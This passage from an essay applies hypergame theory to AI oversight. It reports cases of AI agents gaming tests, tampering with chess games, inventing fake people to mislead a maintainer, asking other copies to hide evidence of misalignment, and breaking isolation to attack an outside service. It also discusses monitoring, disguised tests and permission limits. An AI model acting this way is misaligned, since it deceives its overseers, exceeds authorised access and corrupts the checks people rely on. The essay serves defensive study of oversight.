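Still, unlike the coding overseer, AISI had in effect included a column for "something else" in its picture of the game, because it built the network to find out whether models could discover a route that nobody had planned. It misjudged how likely that column was. In the July test, its picture had no column for real people, so it omitted that possibility rather than misjudging its likelihood.

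### Sorting the cases

| Case | What the overseer's picture lacked | Did the AI system appear to know this? | Did the action break an instruction? | Could the same surprise recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding models look for a ready-made solution** | A search for the answer instead of work on the problem | No clear sign; they searched where there was nothing to find | It went against the purpose of the task | Yes, for developers who look only at test results |
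| **GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in METR's tests** | Bugs that the model could exploit | Unclear, though METR also noted concealment | In some cases | Yes, since new tasks bring new bugs |
| **Models tamper with a chess game** | Actions outside the rules of chess | No clear sign | Only an unstated rule of fair play | Yes, for anyone who lists only legal moves |
| **Agents in AISI's July test approach real people** | Outsiders, and agents that help later agents | Unclear; AISI does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real | No explicit ban, but some actions broke an outside website's terms | The behaviour can; AISI now looks for it |
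| **OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face** | Communication between agents, and unknown flaws in the isolation | Some saw that they were probably outside the task's scope | Yes, it went beyond their authorised access | Less likely in the same form, but other flaws may exist |
| **Two models break into Zero Energy** | The particular routes in | The task did not depend on it | No, breaking in was the task | Yes, with any network too complex to check fully |

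The third column is the hardest to fill in, because an agent can know that an action is forbidden without knowing whether the overseer has thought of it. In *BAITBENCH*, agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, which shows that they knew the rules but not that they knew the overseer had failed to foresee the action. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part.

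Outside investigators usually have less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies report to public incident databases voluntarily, so the entries usually leave out sensitive information such as the agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, an analyst can rarely tell whether the agent was counting on the overseer's ignorance.

An explicit ban on an action is evidence that the overseer had thought of it. An overseer who writes "do not alter the tests" has considered that the agent might alter them, and can be surprised only in the looser sense of having expected it to obey. The clearest examples of actions missing from the overseer's picture of the game are therefore those that broke no specific instruction, like the approaches to real people in AISI's test.

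The entries in the last column depend on the observer. After the July incident, AISI built simulations to see whether models would attack software projects without authorisation, and AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate in its title. That rate isn't comparable with the 10 runs out of 122 in July, because the model and the setting were different. The behaviour surprised AISI in July, but by the time of the simulations AISI was looking for it and could measure how often it happened. Another organisation that runs the same model with open internet access and hasn't read about the incident could still be surprised.

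### What a guarantee covers

These cases support one claim that hypergame theorists would make about oversight. Let $L$ be the set of agent actions that an overseer has listed, and let $v(s,a)$ be its payoff if it follows policy $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. A guarantee usually has the form

$$v(s, a) \ge g \quad \text{for every } a \in L.$$

If the agent's real action set $A$ is larger than $L$, the guarantee does not limit how low the overseer's payoff can fall under the extra actions. In the two-column coding table, an overseer who always accepts is guaranteed at least 2. If the agent alters the tests, the same policy can yield −20, even though the original proof is correct. The equilibrium of accept and solve also fails, because the agent gains 2 by altering the tests instead of solving.

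Thaman found that simple hardening of the test environment lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. This is a large improvement against the six kinds of exploit that Thaman identified, but it provides little evidence about kinds that Thaman did not identify.

An overseer can sometimes get a guarantee without listing actions, by making a result impossible. Gui's models could not find the solution however they searched, because it was not there. But the guarantee depends on describing the environment correctly, so the overseer has to worry about errors in that description instead of actions missing from a list. OpenAI also relied on agents being unable to reach the internet, whatever they tried, and the description of its isolated environment turned out to be wrong.

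This reasoning does not require hypergame theory, since any engineer can see that a proof about two actions does not cover a third. A hypergame adds a record of which side's list of possible actions is too short, so an analyst can work out what that side will do in the meantime. It predicts that the coding overseer will accept work without review. This prediction is useful, but it does not show whether the agent has any picture of the overseer.

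### Errors that need no second player

A simpler explanation is often available. Suppose designers choose a score $S$ that matches what they want, $V$, for all the actions they have in mind. Training then favours whatever scores highest among the actions that the agent can really take:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(a), \qquad \text{where } S(a) = V(a) \text{ only for } a \in L.$$

If some action outside $L$ has a high score and a low value, training can produce an agent that takes it. The formula doesn't include the agent's beliefs about its designers. OpenAI recalls a well-known older example in which an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. We can explain this without supposing that the agent had noticed a gap in its designers' picture of the race.

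This explanation fits the definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, in which an action games the specification if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it, whatever the model thinks. In four pairs of models, using reinforcement learning to train reasoning raised the rate of such actions by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since these models had trained on many maths and coding problems, the increase looks like the spread of habits that training had rewarded.

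Gui reaches the same conclusion about the searches for ready-made solutions, calling them a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer. The searches continued even where no answer could leak, which a habit explains better than a plan based on the overseer's mistakes. Thaman's results also fit this explanation. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model gave an explicit reason for what it did, and Thaman suggests that models often treat the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. If so, a model can use an exploit without considering whether the overseer knows about it.

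An action that began as a learned habit can still depend on what others know. Training could reward a model for shortcuts only where nobody checks, and the resulting habit would include some way of telling where that is. One of the eight settings comes close to this: an email assistant decides whether the user should read a message that suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compare how often the assistant hides this message with how often it hides one about replacing a different product. Hiding the message helps the assistant only if the user doesn't learn of it some other way.

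### Which cases need a hypergame?

The chess games, the searches for ready-made solutions and most of the cheating in METR's tests can be explained without a hypergame. In each, a score or task description left out something the designers wanted, and the model did what scored well. Zero Energy can also be explained without one, because the network had no active defender whose beliefs could matter. Breaking in was a search problem for a single player, even though the models solved it faster than the designers expected.

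The OpenAI incident is different because an error in the reward does not explain why agents kept going when they had the right answer and could not improve their real score. An analyst has to explain their persistence by what they believed about the grader, and OpenAI's slow reaction by its security leaders' belief that the agents were isolated. Because both sides had a wrong picture and neither knew of the other's mistake, this was a hypergame at level 1. The explanation is incomplete, since the agents may also have learned in training to keep going on hard tasks.

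Level 2 requires an agent to make use of somebody else's mistaken picture. The best example is the agent in AISI's test that invented people to influence a maintainer. Its plan could work only if the maintainer believed these people were real contributors. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But it was trying to mislead the maintainer, and AISI's ignorance played no clear part in the plan. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

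METR describes behavior closer to level 2 against an overseer. The incidents that OpenAI shared with it included attempts by a model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment makes sense if the model expects that the overseer does not already know. METR gives no rate for such attempts, and they may be rare.

Deception can be modelled without a hypergame. Poker players all know that bluffing is possible, and game theorists analyse bluffs with ordinary games of incomplete information. A maintainer who knows that some accounts are fake can likewise assign a probability to each new contributor being real. A hypergame is needed only if the agent relies on the other side not having thought of the trick at all, and none of these cases establishes that.

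An experiment could test whether agents rely on an overseer's ignorance of a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* found that prompts about the validity of results reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced it substantially. A ban both forbids an action and reveals that the overseer has thought of it. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some agents that the overseer knows about a particular shortcut, without forbidding it or saying that the overseer will check for it. If that alone made agents stop using the shortcut, they had probably been relying on the overseer's ignorance.

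## Correcting, containing or exploiting a mistaken picture

An overseer may suspect that its picture of an AI agent is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. It can search for actions it has missed, prevent the agent from taking certain actions, or rely on norms to cover what its instructions leave out. If the agent is the mistaken one, the overseer can tell it the truth or deliberately leave it mistaken. Each option has drawbacks, some of which can be compared using the payoffs in the coding example.

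### Searching for missing actions

In adversarial testing, people or other AI systems try to provoke an agent into misbehaving before it does so in real use. The value of a discovery depends on what the agent knows. In the coding example, the missing action causes the overseer a large loss if the agent knows about the gap, and no loss on average if it doesn't. An overseer with a gap in its picture can't tell which is the case, so it has to set a testing budget without knowing how much loss a discovery would prevent.

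Testers can estimate how many harmful actions they have missed. Suppose two teams test the same agent separately. One finds 12 harmful actions and the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's actions, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is left to find. If the lists shared only 3 actions, the same reasoning would give a total of 40, with 21 left to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. The estimate is too low if some actions are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when the teams have similar training and tools.

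An agent can also behave differently when its principal knows more. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses an economic model in which an agent has less reason to learn about its surroundings if its principal knows enough to overrule it. The principal may then do better by staying uninformed, because the agent can believe its promise not to interfere. For most overseers of AI agents, that promise would be far too risky, since it would also keep them from intervening over altered tests.

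### Incident reports as shared discoveries

An overseer can learn from losses others have suffered if it hears about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours, a difference the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws define a critical safety incident the same way, according to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

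| What happens | When it counts as a critical safety incident |
|---|---|
| **Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission** | If death or bodily injury results |
| **A catastrophic risk leads to harm** | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| **The developer loses control of a model** | If this causes death or bodily injury |
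| **A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring** | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it |

An agent altering tests at an ordinary software company would meet none of these conditions. Nobody would be hurt, and the agent would have deceived a customer, while the last row covers only deception of the developer. Even a developer that caught its own agent altering tests would have to report it only if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

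The exception for tests suits the purpose of sharing discoveries, because if a test is designed to provoke some behaviour, somebody has already thought of that behaviour. Deception that turns up in a test of something else can still be reportable, and is more likely to be new.

The conditions on harm fit that purpose less well, because an action can be new and important before it has injured anyone. Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers that a mistake. OpenAI itself wants California to amend the law and expand its safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed, LAist reports in *Newsom orders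 California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Reporting deadlines don't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. New York's 72 hours start when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so it can't postpone the report by leaving an investigation open. In California, members of the public can also report incidents that the developer's staff have missed, using the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

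Other overseers will learn little from these reports. Both states exempt them from public-records law, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A company that runs the same model might therefore wait a year and still not learn which action to look for. NASA's reporting system for US aviation is a better example because it removes names but publishes what happened.

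Publishing details carries a risk, since attackers can read them and future models may learn from them. The risk is small for an action such as altering tests, which agents already find without help. It may be large for a new way of breaking into networks, and under both laws, officials must leave out information that would endanger public safety or a developer's security.

### Putting actions out of reach

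An overseer can prevent the agent from taking the action missing from its table instead of adding a column for it. For example, if the agent can write only to the folder that contains the program, and the tests are in a different folder, the agent can no longer alter the tests and the overseer's two-column table becomes correct.

The overseer could have made this rule without thinking of altered tests. To write a list of allowed actions, it only has to know what the work requires, whereas to write a list of forbidden actions it has to foresee misuses. An allowed list is also much easier to correct from experience, because if the overseer leaves off a legitimate action, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains the same day, while a misuse left off a forbidden list may go unnoticed for months.

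The price is usefulness. Some programming tasks really do require changes to the tests. If a share $x$ of tasks need them, the restricted agent reports failure on those, and the overseer gets 2 instead of 10. Its average payoff is

$$10(1-x) + 2x = 10 - 8x.$$

If 5% of tasks need new tests, this is 9.6, compared with 6.8 when the agent is free to alter the tests and both sides know it. The restriction is worthwhile until about 39% of tasks need new tests, so it would be useless for an agent whose job is to write tests.

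Removing permissions also reduces the number of ways an agent can combine its steps. Cutting an agent's 20 kinds of step to 5 leaves only 3,125 sequences of five steps, few enough for a program to try them all.

None of this helps if the agent can do more than its permissions appear to allow, as when a program on the allowed list can write to any folder. A limit that doesn't hold can be worse than no limit, because the overseer relies on it. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, study attackers who mislead the operator of an industrial plant. They find that an attacker need not change the plant, and that misleading the operator about its safe limits can do more damage than distorting the operator's goals. An overseer should therefore try the forbidden actions from an account with the agent's permissions, and repeat the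 test whenever the software changes.

### Norms for actions nobody listed

Some work needs permissions so broad that nobody can list what they allow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare instructions to an AI system with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as incomplete. People can't foresee every event, covering all the events they do foresee would cost too much, and courts can't verify some facts. Designers who specify a reward for an AI system face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in the reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

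They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker on the same terms would walk round it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that it has implied terms, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase.

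The worker and her employer have no common list of possible events, but they have common knowledge of how their community would settle a question the contract leaves open. In hypergame terms, their pictures of the game can contain different actions without much harm, because both sides judge a new action the same way.

The same would work in the coding example. Undetected alteration is worth 8 to the agent and solving the task is worth 6. Suppose the agent also loses $k$ whenever it does something that programmers would condemn. If $k$ is above 2, the agent solves the task whatever it believes about reviews, and the overseer doesn't need to learn about the third column.

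Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system would have to predict what the relevant community would condemn and count that as a loss, somewhat as people feel guilt. They think writing a particular set of norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients may object to breaking it. They concede that outside penalties, such as damages or a lost reputation, are hard to transfer to an AI system.

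Later work has narrowed the question of whose norms to use. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the norms should fit the AI system's role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), by Karolina Stańczak and colleagues, applies the contract argument to language models and suggests that an incomplete objective can be an opportunity because users can help complete it.

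In 2018, getting a machine to understand norms at all seemed to be the hard part. Current models can usually explain why altering tests is wrong, but the agents in *BAITBENCH* often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Such an agent knows the norm but gives it too little weight. Norms also offer less guidance on actions with no human precedent, such as ten copies of one agent leaving notes for each other.

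### Decoys in cyber defence

Most hypergame work on exploiting another player's mistake is about cyber defence. Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues (2016) describe a company employee who may want to steal data and an administrator who can plant bait, such as a file that raises an alarm when opened, in *Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame*. Their model predicts that, without bait, the employee steals the data and the administrator finds out afterwards.

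| What the employee believes | What the administrator does | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| **There is no bait** | Plants bait | The employee searches for data and the bait exposes the theft |
| **There is bait, and the administrator thinks nobody knows** | Plants bait | The employee does nothing, so no data leaks and nobody gets caught |
| **There is bait, though in fact there is none** | Plants signs of bait, such as fake invoices for decoy software | The employee does nothing, and the administrator saves the cost of real bait |

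The bait thus catches thieves only while they are unaware of it, but it protects the data in every row. Gutierrez and colleagues note that this unawareness doesn't last, because once news of a capture spreads, later thieves will expect bait and have some idea how it works.

The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues lists more recent work on where to place decoys, how to deal with several attackers at once, and what happens when both sides spread false information. One study examines which sensors a defender should reveal so that the hidden ones cause the most surprise. All of this work assumes that the defender never needs to convince the opponent of anything true, whereas an overseer will usually want its agent to believe some later message.

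### Honesty towards the agent

The main argument for leaving an AI system mistaken is that correcting it can make tests less informative. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the overseer can learn about its ordinary behaviour only from tests that look like ordinary work. The tester in the honesty game would lose the chance to observe that behaviour if she explained what she was looking for.

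False beliefs can also cause the harm that an overseer is trying to prevent. Telling OpenAI's agents truthfully that the grader checked only the answers would have given some of them one less reason to keep attacking Hugging Face.

The coding example gives a second argument for candour. Suppose the overseer has discovered altered tests, and the agent still thinks the overseer always accepts.

| What the overseer does next | What the agent does | Overseer's average payoff |
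|---|---|---|
| **Keeps quiet and reviews everything** | Always alters the tests | −3 |
| **Tells the agent that it knows about altered tests** | Alters them 2/19 of the time | 6.8 |
| **Announces that it will review just over a quarter of the work, and does so** | Always solves the task | 9.5 |

By keeping quiet, the overseer catches the agent but gets no finished programs. The announcement works best because altering the tests is then worth slightly less than 6 to the agent. It works only if the agent believes it, however. If the agent gives probability $h$ to the announcement being true, and otherwise expects no reviews, the overseer has to announce and carry out reviews at a rate of at least

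$$r = \frac{1}{4h}.$$

The overseer has to review a quarter of the work with full trust, and half of it when $h$ is one half. If $h$ falls below one quarter, even announcing that it will review everything is not enough. An overseer caught in a lie therefore has to do reviews later that an honest overseer could have skipped.

This drawback may be greater with AI systems than with human employees, because one model does the work of many people and its successors may train on published accounts of how developers tested it. Frequent false claims that a situation is real could also teach a model to doubt true ones.

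Developers have not settled the matter. Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to run for real. The company hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it when it counts. This leaves room for disguised tests, and the constitution doesn't define which occasions count.

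An overseer can keep most of the benefit of disguised tests without lying. It can tell the system that some tasks are tests made to look like real work, without saying which. The system then lacks information but has no false belief, like a traveller who knows that customs officers check bags at random. Such tests no longer show what the system would do if it had never heard of tests, but current models have already read about them. The overseer should also keep some kinds of message out of tests, such as an order to stop or a statement that real people are affected, so that the system has no reason to doubt them.

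Truthful messages may also fail to correct a model's mistaken picture. The model may take a statement about oversight as a sign of another test, and the overseer can't easily check what the model believes. Even so, an overseer that has never lied to a model has a better chance of convincing it than one that has.

### Writing the hypergame of an oversight arrangement

Writing down the two pictures of the game makes it easier to choose whether to correct, contain or exploit a mistake. Someone other than the overseer should do this, or at least help, because the overseer can't list what it has never thought of.

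| Step | In the coding example |
|---|---|
| **1. List everyone whose choices matter** | The overseer, the agent and any other agents that can edit the same files |
| **2. Take the overseer's picture from documents written before any incident** | The review checklist covers solved tasks and reported failures |
| **3. Take the agent's actions from its permissions and from what similar agents have done** | It can also write to the test files |
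| **4. Rank the outcomes as each side sees them** | The agent seems to prefer undetected alteration to solving the task |
| **5. Record who knows about each difference, and the evidence for it** | Nothing shows that the agent has seen the checklist, so start with level 1 and keep level 2 as the worse case |
| **6. Solve each picture, combine the moves, then vary the doubtful entries** | The overseer accepts everything; the agent may alter some tests at level 1 and alters all of them at level 2, unless alteration is worth less than 6 to it |
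| **7. Choose a remedy and work out how it changes each picture** | Locking the test files makes the overseer's picture true, while announcing reviews changes what the agent expects |
| **8. Write down a result that would refute the model** | If the next 20 accepted tasks include one honest solution, the level 2 version is wrong |

Gutierrez and colleagues build their models in a similar order and also recommend trying other plausible preferences. When they make the informed employee more willing to risk capture, the predicted result stays the same, which is some reason to trust it. In the coding example, the prediction depends on how much the agent values alteration, so the overseer should look for evidence about that payoff before it pays for reviews.

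The third step is the hardest. If the agent has a general-purpose shell, the analyst will never finish listing its actions. The overseer should then narrow the agent's permissions before writing the hypergame for the actions that remain.
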